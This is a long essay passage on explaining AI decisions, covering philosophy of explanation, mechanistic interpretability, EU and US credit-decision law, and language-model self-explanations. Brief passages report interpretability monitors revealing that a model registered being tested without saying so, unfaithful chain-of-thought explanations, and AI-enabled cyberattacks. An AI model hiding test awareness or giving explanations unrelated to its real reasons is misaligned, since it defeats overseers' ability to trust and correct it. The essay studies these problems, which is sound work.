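Suppose a network gets two sums right. One explanation treats the sums as unrelated and gives the network an even chance on each. The probability of getting both right is then 0.25, and the measure is log₂(0.25/0.25) = 0. Another explanation attributes both answers to a single part of the network, which has an even chance of working. That raises the probability to 0.5 and the measure to log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit, because this explanation connects the two answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that current methods often neglect this virtue, along with simplicity and general laws. They also link understanding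 to compression, but note that compressing a file doesn't usually make it easier to understand.

The flagpole is a problem here too. Kitcher replied that deriving heights from shadows would need an extra pattern of argument that adds nothing, since the way people built the pole already accounts for its height. Eric Barnes objected that this reply doesn't always work. With Newton's laws, an astronomer can calculate a planet's past positions from its future ones as easily as its future positions from its past ones. The two patterns unify equally well, even though the planet's future positions don't explain its past ones.

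Unification suits questions about networks in general better than questions about one output. In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) asks why training so often finds good weights when it could get stuck with poor ones. For some simple networks with only linear layers, theorists have proved that training won't get stuck. Räz calls this a "how-possibly" explanation, because it shows how training could succeed without showing that real networks succeed for the same reason.

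### Parts and what they do

Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver argued in 2000 that explanations in much of science describe mechanisms. A mechanism consists of parts and their activities, organised so that they produce the thing to be explained. A biologist explains circulation, for instance, by describing what the heart's chambers and valves do and in what order.

The difficulty is deciding how much detail to give. Hilary Putnam imagined a square peg that won't go through a round hole. In principle, a physicist could deduce this from the positions of all the atoms in the peg and the board. But a better explanation is that both are rigid and the peg is too wide, which would also explain the result if they were made of any other rigid material. A network's weights are like the atoms in the peg. They determine what the network does, but an explanation has to describe larger parts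 whose roles people can understand.

### Approximate models of a model

Feature attribution methods such as LIME replace the network with a simpler model instead of looking for its parts. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare these simpler models with the approximate models scientists use. Newtonian physics, for example, is accurate enough for most everyday engineering, but GPS would be too inaccurate if engineers ignored general relativity.

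The philosopher Mary Hesse divided the properties of a scientific model into those that match the real thing, those that don't, and those nobody has checked. When billiard balls model gas molecules, for example, their motion matches but their colour doesn't. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that people can rely on an approximation only if they know where it holds, where it breaks down and where its behaviour is uncertain. Experts who know this can use the approximation to answer their own what-if questions, but it may mislead everyone else.

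Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a neural network that also gives our applicant a score of 14. Near her debt of 15 thousand, each thousand less adds 0.8 points, and a local approximation captures this correctly. But in the network, reducing debt below 10 thousand adds no further points. The approximation predicts that cutting her debt to 7.5 thousand would raise her score to 20 and get her approved, while the network would give her only 18.

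Features can also depend on each other in ways that a weighted sum misses. Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow an example from Miller, in which someone hears that a creature has six legs and four wings and concludes that it is a bee. They wouldn't change their mind if they learned that it has three wings, because a bee can lose a wing, but they might if it has two, because flies have two. To accept that it was a spider, they would want to hear that it had eight legs and no wings. This reasoning can't be described by giving legs one fixed weight and wings another.

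Defenders of these methods reply that science often explains with false models. Physicists explain the pressure of a gas by imagining molecules that take up no space and don't attract each other, which is not true of any real gas. Räz argues that an explanation must be grounded in facts but also simple enough to grasp, and that idealisation makes it simpler but less true. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, rejects approximate explanations because they are wrong, and recommends using models that people can understand directly. Räz agrees wherever such models predict as well as opaque ones, and recent results suggest they can for data in tables, such as loan records.

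The reply answers an objection to all approximation, but Mittelstadt and colleagues mainly complained that nobody tells users where the approximation fails. Physicists know that the ideal gas law fails at high pressure. The lender could give a similar warning by running the network on figures increasingly far from the applicant's until the approximation no longer matched. Even then, the comparison with gases would be imperfect, because ideal and real gases both exert pressure when molecules hit the walls, whereas a weighted sum can match a network's outputs without sharing any of its steps.

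### Taking a network apart

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify parts of a trained network that do recognisable jobs and work out how those parts together produce the network's behaviour. The philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argued in 2024 that this is a search for mechanistic explanations like those in biology. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) agree in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, and cite Kästner and Crook for the view that this search requires a coordinated programme of experiments to repeatedly test and refine hypotheses.

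Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for a scientific explanation of a neural network. It must be about the network itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, give an unbroken causal chain from input to output, and make predictions that could turn out to be false. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, as a lookup table of a loan model's scores would, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's.

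Researchers need evidence that a part of the network does the job they attribute to it. Suppose they think that a certain pattern of activity in the lender's network represents heavy debt. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding:

- **Information:** the pattern should reveal which applicants have heavy debts.
- **Use:** removing the pattern should make the network's predictions worse.
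- **Misrepresentation:** inserting the pattern while the network processes someone with small debts should make it treat that person as heavily indebted.

A pattern that passed only the first test might be a mere sign, like a barometer reading before a storm.

#### How GPT-2 picks a name

Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022) described one of the best-known mechanisms, or "circuits", in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, continues sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary". The model has 144 attention heads, which are components that move information from one word to another, and the circuit contains 26 of them. In outline, it works like this:

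1. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice.
2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. Those later heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", into the output.

Wang and colleagues measured the difference between the model's scores for the two names, so they were explaining why it chose "Mary" rather than "John". In the complete model, the difference averaged 3.56. When they replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences, the difference was 3.10, 87% of the original. A difference in scores is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one, and 3.10 makes it about 22 times as likely.

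Wang and colleagues also ran into the problem of backup causes. When they switched off the three main heads that copy the name, the difference in scores fell by only about 5%, because other heads took over. By a but-for test, the three heads hardly mattered. By the same test, an assassin would not have caused a death if a partner was ready to shoot. The researchers dealt with this by including the backup heads in the circuit.

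The 87% figure measures behavioural faithfulness, and it depends on what the researchers substituted for the activity they removed. Joseph Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that such choices can change scores of this kind considerably. The circuit also covers only one kind of sentence, in a model that is tiny by today's standards.

#### Does a simpler program match the network?

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a more systematic way to test whether an explanation's steps are the network's own, called causal abstraction. Researchers write a simple program, then claim that some of the network's internal activity plays the same role as one of the program's variables. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the researchers think that it adds the first two before it adds the third. They can test this as follows:

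1. They run the network on 4, 1 and 9, and record the activity that supposedly holds the sum of the first two numbers, which is 5.
2. They run it on 1, 2 and 3, which would normally give 6, but insert the recorded activity.
3. They check the output. If they are right, it should be 5 + 3 = 8. If the activity holds the sum of the last two numbers instead, it should be 1 + 10 = 11.

They repeat this with many pairs of inputs and count how often the network does what the program predicts. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2023) applied a version of this test to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights, as it judged whether a price was between two limits. They found activity that corresponded to two yes-or-no variables, one for each limit. A program that sent applicants to an officer if they scored from 12 to just under 20 could also use one such variable for each limit.

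A network can pass this test without implementing the program. Researchers have to specify how the network's activity translates into the program's variables, and a complicated enough translation can perform the program's computation itself. Denis Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that, if any translation is allowed, practically any network matches any program. In one of their experiments, language models with random weights perfectly matched a program for choosing between names like "Mary" and "John", even though the models couldn't do the task. A match is therefore good evidence only if the translation is simple.

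Careful researchers can also reach conflicting explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a case in which two teams studied the same model on the same mathematical task and proposed mechanisms that could not both be right. Wilson Wu and colleagues later gave a fuller account of networks trained on this task, which is to combine one rearrangement of five objects with another. They tested their account by using it to prove how accurate the networks were. This test is unusually demanding because an explanation can sound right without making a proof shorter. For 45% of the networks they trained, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy and took a third of the time needed to check every input. They could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations.

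### Is there one right set of parts?

To explain a whole network, researchers need a general way to divide it into parts. Single neurons, the network's smallest computing units, seemed unsuitable because some respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading theory, called superposition, was that a network that represents more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore trained other networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the mixed activity into "features" that are easier to interpret.

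The results depend partly on the researchers' own choices. Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder assume that only a few features are active at once and that these features add up in a simple way. The autoencoder's settings also affect how many features it finds, so researchers can end up with one broad feature or several narrow ones. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct set of parts, so they don't consider this a failure. Biologists likewise study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. The best choice of parts for a network depends on the researcher's goal, such as controlling its outputs or detecting deception. Williams and colleagues also recommend paying more attention to behaviour, since odd mistakes can reveal how a system works. For example, errors only on sums that involve carrying would suggest that a network handles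 the digits separately.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that each network has a single underlying explanation, but they accept that the purpose determines how precisely to describe it. These views are partly compatible. The loan score of 14 is 20 − 12 + 6, and someone could group the first two terms as "affordability", worth 8 points, and treat years in the job separately. This grouping may help a reader, but it describes a step in the mechanism only if the program computes the 8 as an intermediate value.

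Some researchers now think they gave up on neurons too early. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that the field misread its main examples, and suggests that the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both have. It also reports that after ordinary improvements to the design of InceptionV1, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to language models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model raised its error by only 2.9%.

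Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that neurons are easier to interpret when researchers look at what the neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes the word "John" both in text about the password cracker John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on what activates this neuron doesn't mention "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. But Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so knowing what each neuron does isn't enough to explain how they work together.

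Other experts remain unconvinced. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

### How long would a complete explanation be?

Even if researchers understood every part of a network, the full explanation might be too long to read. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) proves that four conditions cannot all hold: the task is complex, the model performs well, the explanation is short enough to understand, and the explanation is completely faithful. In the paper, an explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program could use it to calculate the probability of every possible output, to any precision.

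The proof uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces something. Suppose someone has a completely faithful explanation of how a model responds to a question. They can calculate the probability of each answer and assign shorter codes to likelier answers. The explanation and the code for the correct answer are then enough to reconstruct that answer, so together they can't be much shorter than the shortest program that gets from the question to the answer. In bits, and leaving out a constant:

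surprise + length + 2 × log₂(length + 1) ≥ complexity of the answer

Here "length" is the length of the explanation, and "surprise" is −log₂ of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, so a good model has low surprise. The logarithm on the left is the number of bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

If the correct answer has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the model's surprise is 1,000 bits, the explanation must contain at least about 8,974 bits. At 7 bits per character, that is nearly 1,300 characters, or less than a page. An answer's complexity can never exceed its length by more than a constant, so the inequality never requires the explanation of one response to be much longer than the response. For a decision with three possible outcomes, the required length is close to zero.

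The result matters more for an explanation of the whole model. The same reasoning applies to a million questions taken together, where the complexity of a single explanation must be at least the complexity of all the correct answers minus the model's total surprise. The lender's formula is short and completely faithful, so if repayment depends on much more than three figures, the formula must predict it less well than a more complex model could.

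Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for a given use, and that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete. Their proof covers only complete faithfulness, so it does not show how close to complete faithfulness a short explanation can come.

### From full explanation to monitoring

Two leading groups have, for practical reasons, stopped treating full explanation as their main goal. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards safety problems on which it could measure progress. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. His team had long aimed to understand networks fully by dividing them into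 parts and describing how the parts interact, but it now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey argues that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who only read what a model writes may miss more. Lindsey adds that AI systems have also misbehaved in serious ways, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and investigators need to know what led to each incident. A complete account of the network would tell them, but the team has found one difficult to produce, and the investigators can't wait for it.

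*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the newer tools for translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language. One copy of the model is trained to describe the activity, and another is trained to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must contain much of the information in the activity. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but had not written that it was.

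The training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful, so the researchers checked their case studies with other methods. Even an accurate description covers only the information present at one point in the calculation, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition requires an explanation to trace the steps from there to the output. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, although they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

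### When a system cites biology

A clinician who asks for the biological basis of a system's advice wants an explanation of the biology, not of the system. The system can give a correct textbook answer even if that answer is not the reason for its advice.

Suppose a system recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a diabetes drug, to a patient with early kidney disease. Its stated reason is that such drugs lower the pressure in the kidneys' filters, which is true. But the model may have learned from hospital records that a certain specialist's patients usually get this drug, and recommended it because her name was in the file. A developer could check by changing the name and running the model again. The clinician sees only the stated reason, which is biologically correct, and so has no reason to suspect a problem until the same specialist sends a patient who shouldn't take the drug.

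In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model trained on hospital records that had learned that pneumonia patients were less likely to die if they also had asthma. The pattern was real because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and treatment there lowered their risk. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, it would have denied these patients that treatment. Inspecting the model revealed the pattern, but explaining it required knowing how hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma.

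Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an opaque model can still help us understand the world if enough evidence connects it to the phenomenon. She calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty". A network that classifies skin lesions has strong support, because medical research has established how a lesion's appearance relates to cancer. A network that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs lacks such support, because it might be responding to grooming or the camera angle. Knowing every step of its calculation would not supply the missing evidence. Räz similarly holds that what a network reveals about the world is explanatory only if the network doesn't rely on misleading features.

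Medicine has no single standard for an explanation, and *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (Mattioli and Pelillo, 2026) reviews the debate. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson require a causal claim to have both statistical evidence that the cause makes a difference and evidence of a mechanism that could produce the effect. Alex John London argues that doctors often do well without knowing the mechanism, and that an AI system's accuracy should therefore count for more than its explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin, for example, for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. Florian Boge and Axel Mosig reply that explanations of medical AI should offer causal hypotheses that researchers can test.

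Mattioli and Pelillo conclude that the right type of explanation depends on the task. Feature attribution may be enough to communicate a patient's risk, but a doctor who has to justify an intervention needs a counterfactual or a mechanism. They also warn that plausible but unfaithful explanations can create misplaced confidence. London's argument doesn't remove this danger, because it supports using a well-tested model without a biological explanation, not adding an explanation unrelated to how the model produced its advice.

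The lender is better placed than the clinician, because it can compare its formula with the evidence. If research shows that heavy debts lead to missed payments, this supports the formula's deduction of points for debt. But the research might also support deducting 0.5 or 1.1 points per thousand instead of the 0.8 that the lender chose. With 0.5, our applicant would have scored 18.5, and with 1.1 she would have scored 9.5 and been refused.

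## What kind of explanation does the law require?

An applicant who is refused a loan may want to challenge the decision if the lender's formula deducts too many points for debt. She first needs to know the lender's reasons, and both EU and US law entitle her to some of them.

### Why decision-makers must give reasons

Judges who pass a criminal sentence have to explain it, so that the defendant can detect and challenge any mistake or impropriety. Their reasons also guide people outside the case. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, calls reasoning the central part of a judgment, and notes that any citizen may evaluate a published judgment or rely on it in later proceedings. Having to give reasons also restrains judges, because a sentence they cannot defend in writing is harder to impose.

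The duty to explain has many exceptions, and *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) found little consistency in when US law requires reasons. Juries don't have to explain why they believed a witness, partly because jurors accountable to the public might choose popular verdicts over correct ones. Married couples once had to prove adultery, abuse or desertion to get a divorce, but now need no specific reason. People generally expect an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, finding an error would be useful, and there is reason to suspect one. Credit rules drop the last condition, so a refused applicant can ask for reasons without needing grounds to suspect a mistake.

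### Explaining a decision and justifying it

An explanation of a decision describes how it came about, while a justification gives reasons to think it was right. If an officer refused our applicant because he dislikes people from her town, his dislike would explain the refusal but not justify it. A lawyer might later find that her income was too low for the loan, which would justify the refusal even though it played no part in the officer's decision.

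Judges usually offer both an explanation and a justification of a decision in the same document. But people are often wrong about why they decided something, so a judge's written reasons may justify the decision better than they explain it.

Explanation and justification are easier to separate with a model. The lender can use its formula to explain why the applicant's debt lowers her score by 12 points, but it also has to justify the deduction, which includes showing that the law allows it to consider debt.

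### Three questions a legal explanation should answer

Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that an explanation should let an observer determine how much a particular input influenced a decision. To do so, it must answer at least one of three questions.

| Question | Type of explanation | An answer for our applicant |
|---|---|---|
| What were the main factors? | Feature attribution, which is contrastive if it names the comparison | Compared with the average applicant, she lost 4 points for debt and 2 each for income and years in the job. |
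| Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? | Counterfactual | Yes. With 7.5 thousand less debt, she would have got the loan. |
| Why did similar cases get different decisions, or different cases the same one? | Case-based and contrastive | The lender approved a customer with the same debt and years in the job, but he earned 12 thousand more. |

An investigator can answer all three questions by running the model on different inputs. To find out whether race affected a loan decision, they can change only the applicant's race and see whether the outcome changes. If it does, the law doesn't require an account of the steps inside the model. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore ask only that an explanation be faithful to the model's behaviour, at least for cases close to the one in dispute.

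This is harder when the inputs are not things people have names for. A security system that recognises faces takes in pixels, so testing it for bias against women requires a second face that differs from the first only in gender. The lender also has to decide in advance what data to collect and keep. A doctor can often explain a diagnosis years later, but a lender that deletes an applicant's figures cannot rerun her case. The lender also needs a record of someone's race to check whether its model has reconstructed it from other data, and it may have avoided collecting that record.

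### The EU's data protection regulation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

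The word "explanation" appears in Recital 71 but not in either article. The recital is part of the regulation's preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles but does not create rights by itself. Lawyers therefore disagreed about whether a right to an explanation existed.

The Court of Justice of the European Union decided in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the law does require an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The agency told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

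A court in Vienna asked an expert what information CK should receive. The expert listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which that value stayed the same. The expert said the agency should also list the scores it had produced with the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

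The Court of Justice held that the agency must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that CK can understand which of her data it used, however complex the system is. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough, the Court held. It added that the Vienna court could find it clear enough for the agency to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

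That is a counterfactual explanation, much like those Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. But the Court offered it only as a possibility, and a single counterfactual would probably not meet the Court's other requirements, because it can leave out data the lender used.

The judgment in effect requires an explanation to be both faithful and understandable. A complex formula is completely faithful but doesn't help CK. A simple approximation might be easy to understand, but it may not describe the procedure the agency actually applied.

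Suppose the lender has dismissed its officers and automatically refuses everyone who scores below 20. It could write to our applicant:

"We used your income, your debt and your years in the job. Income and years raise your score, and debt lowers it. You scored 14 and needed 20. We would have approved you with 7,500 less debt, 12,000 more income or three more years in your job."

This combines counterfactuals with a short global explanation of the model.

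If the lender keeps its officers, a human decides her case, and Article 22 may not apply. Whether it does depends on how much the officer relies on the score. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated the agency's score as itself a decision, because the bank relied on it heavily and almost always refused applicants whose scores were too low. The same reasoning might apply to our lender if its officers nearly always refused people who scored 14.

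These articles still applied in December 2026, but the EU may amend them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that under the proposal Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March, national governments had apparently dropped that change from their draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments agreed their position in October. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament should have its position by February, after which the two sides have to negotiate.

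### The EU's AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of certain decisions based on the output of "high-risk" AI systems. These include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also applies when a human makes the final decision.

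Article 86 could therefore help our applicant if an officer refused her. The lender might write: "Our model gave you a score of 14, mainly because of your debt, and passed your case to an officer. He refused the loan because the main employer in your town is about to close." This is partly a contextual explanation, since the closure is not among the model's inputs. Article 86 does not require a counterfactual, so the lender does not have to say what would have changed the officer's mind.

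It is less clear when she can use this right. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, although Prajescu and Confalonieri give 2 August 2027 for Article 86. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains that the EU separated the AI Act from the rest of the Digital Omnibus to extend its deadlines before August. The Commission had proposed giving systems used for credit until December 2027 at the latest. The governments gave the amendments final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

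Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties on high-risk systems, but it depends on that chapter's definition of "high-risk". A lender could argue that a delay to those duties also delays the right to an explanation. For now, the GDPR gives an applicant a safer basis for a claim, provided the decision was automated.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. But the official commentary on the regulation allows the lender to name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant, so a notice could list only "amount of debt".

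The commentary describes two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose the reasons. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed. Suppose people who just reach 20 have, on average, an income of 50, a debt of 15 and 3.5 years in the job. The table shows how many points our applicant gains or loses against each group.

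| Compared with | Income | Debt | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| Applicants who just passed | −5 | 0 | −1 |

The first method gives debt as the main reason for her denial, while the second gives income and doesn't list debt. Both notices would describe the formula accurately. The second is the better contrastive explanation because it compares her with people who got the outcome she wanted, but it could leave her unaware that she would have got the loan with 7.5 thousand less debt. Regulation B requires lenders to state the main factors in a decision, and an accurate statement of those factors may be poor advice.

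The commentary also covers applicants whom an officer refuses after they score in a middle band. The lender must draw its reasons from both the score and the officer's review, so it would have to tell our applicant about the main factors in her score and about the employer's closure.

### Trade secrets

Lenders and credit agencies often want to keep their formulas secret. The woman who brought the SCHUFA case learned her score and roughly how the agency calculated it, but the agency refused to disclose the factors, citing trade secrecy, as Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* recounts.

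In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information when disclosure would compromise a trade secret. An organisation that thinks an explanation contains a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which must weigh the competing interests in each case and decide how much the person may see.

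Doshi-Velez and colleagues think that running a model can produce explanations without revealing its contents. This is more reassuring for a company that uses a neural network than for our lender. Three counterfactuals from a neural network would reveal little beyond one applicant's case, but the three in our lender's letter are enough to work out its whole approval boundary. A US notice that only names factors protects the formula much better, but the applicant learns less from it.

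### Can she contest the decision?

The information our applicant needs depends on what she thinks went wrong. If the lender recorded her debt wrongly, she only has to see the figure. The reason "amount of debt" might make her suspicious, but it would not show her the error. Article 15 also gives her access to the personal data the lender used, where she could find it.

An applicant who thinks the lender miscalculated her score needs enough of the formula to repeat the calculation. CK had good reason to suspect a similar error, because the score she received did not fit the refusal. The Court said the agency would have to explain any difference between that score and the assessment behind the refusal. But if the formula stays secret, CK has to rely on an authority or a court to check that explanation.

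She might instead suspect that the lender treated a similar applicant better. A case-based explanation would help most, and the list of scores that the Vienna expert wanted would have allowed comparisons with other people. That list could also expose their data, so the Court's procedure for trade secrets applies to it. None of the three laws generally entitles her to see a similar applicant's case.

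Finally, she may object to the rule itself, for instance because it deducts too much for debt or disadvantages women. A counterfactual doesn't help much here, because it takes the rule for granted and shows only how her figures would have to change. She needs a justification of the rule or statistics about its effects. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that some discrimination is visible only across many decisions. In US cases about jobs, housing and jury selection, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes a race or gender can be enough to require the decision-maker to explain itself.

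### When a lawyer reads a model's reasons

An explanation can also be faithful to a model without giving a lawyer any grounds to argue about. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) studied a classifier that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. They used 3,146 cases, half of them with violations. The classifier, a small language model trained on legal texts, reached an F1 score of 0.77 (1 is perfect).

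The researchers used two methods to extract "rationales", the passages that supposedly account for a prediction. MaRC looks for short passages that preserve the prediction on their own and whose removal weakens it. ISR tries several attribution methods, including LIME, and keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most.

For the legal test, one expert read the facts of ten cases in which the court had found a violation, five about fair trials and five about private and family life. This expert knew the outcomes and marked the passages that supported them. A second expert then read 30 sets of passages, each chosen by the first expert or by one of the methods, without the surrounding text. They judged whether each set supported a violation and whether it was enough to establish one.

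| Source of the passages | Sufficiency for the model | Comprehensiveness for the model | Failed both legal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.45 | Not tested |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |

Many of the passages MaRC extracted were fragments, such as "stated that, based" or pieces of dates. The first expert had marked whole paragraphs that gave the story in order, and the second expert found these far more sufficient. The first expert's passages were also shorter in total, at 3,959 tokens against MaRC's 5,183, so they were not more sufficient just because they included more text.

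Only one person judged the passages, and only for ten cases, although the title mentions "experts". Four legal experts had worked out the guidelines on twelve pilot decisions, which makes the judgements less arbitrary. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to ISR, because the researchers limited each of its passages to 2.5% of the text. They tried using language models from 2024 in place of a second expert, but even the best agreed only moderately with the first on sufficiency (a kappa of 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with an uncertainty range of 0.05 to 0.71).

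The passages ISR selected were hardly more sufficient for the model than random ones, so they may have failed the legal tests because of a flaw in the method. MaRC's passages scored much better on both measures of faithfulness, but most of them still failed the legal tests. The classifier may have been relying on names, dates and stock phrases that tend to accompany violations. These fragments are not legal grounds, so someone who lost a case on such a prediction could not dispute them as such, but she could use them to argue that no court should rely on the classifier.

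## Can language models explain their own outputs?

Researchers have to work out which passages mattered to a legal classifier because it can't describe its own predictions, whereas a language model can write its own explanation. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads each application and replies "approve", "officer" or "refuse". If our applicant asks why her case went to an officer, the model can give her any of the five types of explanation. It could write that her debt ruled out approval, that 7.5 thousand less debt would have been enough, that it approved a similar applicant last month, that jobs are scarce in her town, or that research links heavy debts to missed payments. All five would probably be well written, but asking for an explanation doesn't make it true of the model, and the similar applicant may not exist.

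A self-explanation is a language model's account of its own output. The model may write it before the answer, as step-by-step reasoning (a "chain of thought"), or afterwards. Only an explanation written before the answer can influence it, because the model takes in the text it has already written.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that asking a model for an explanation runs the model again. The new run produces text in the form of a justification, which Sarkar calls an "exoplanation" because it does not report how the first run reached its answer. This is a good reason not to accept self-explanations without evidence, but it doesn't show that they are false, because both runs use the same weights. If those weights made the applicant's debt count against her, they may also lead the model to mention it. Only experiments can show how often this happens.

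### Reasons and causes

The psychologist Bertram Malle found that people explain intentional acts differently from other events. If Anna trips, people look for a cause, such as a loose paving stone. But if she takes an umbrella to work, they cite her reasons, which are that she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Knobe and Malle distinguish these reasons from causes such as stable traits. Anna's cautious nature may help explain why she took the umbrella, but she didn't consider it when deciding to take one.

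Miller reports Maartje de Graaf and Malle's argument that because people assign human-like traits to artificial agents, they will expect explanations of the agents' behaviour in the same terms. Research on self-driving cars supports this. *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025) presents more than 1,300 explanations that people gave of 14 driving scenarios. Participants rated explanations that cited a purpose, such as changing lanes to reach an exit, significantly higher than counterfactual ones. It made no difference whether a person or a computer was driving. These ratings measure which explanations people prefer, and a preferred explanation may not describe what happened in the car's software.

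Researchers disagree about whether such reasons apply to language models. The lender's model might write that it wanted to avoid a loss and believed the applicant would struggle to repay. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, find it useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs. They infer a belief from a model's behaviour and use it to predict the model's outputs. This method generally works better for more capable models.

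Goals are harder to attribute to language models than to animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that people can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they have a good idea of what it wants, such as food or safety. Nobody is sure what a language model wants, if it wants anything. An animal's actions can also contradict the impression it gives, but a model in a conversation only produces text, so its words and its actions are hard to tell apart.

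The lender can still compare the model's decisions with its stated reasons. If the stated reason is heavy debt, the decision should be different for someone who owes little. This check works whether or not anything inside the model should be called a "belief".

People are often wrong about their own reasons too, as *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) notes, citing Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977). In one of their experiments, shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings favoured the pair on the far right. They said they had chosen it for its quality, and nobody mentioned its position. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) found something similar in language models. After seeing example questions whose correct answer was always option A, the models favoured A on new questions, but their explanations did not mention the pattern.

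### Can a model find its own decision boundary?

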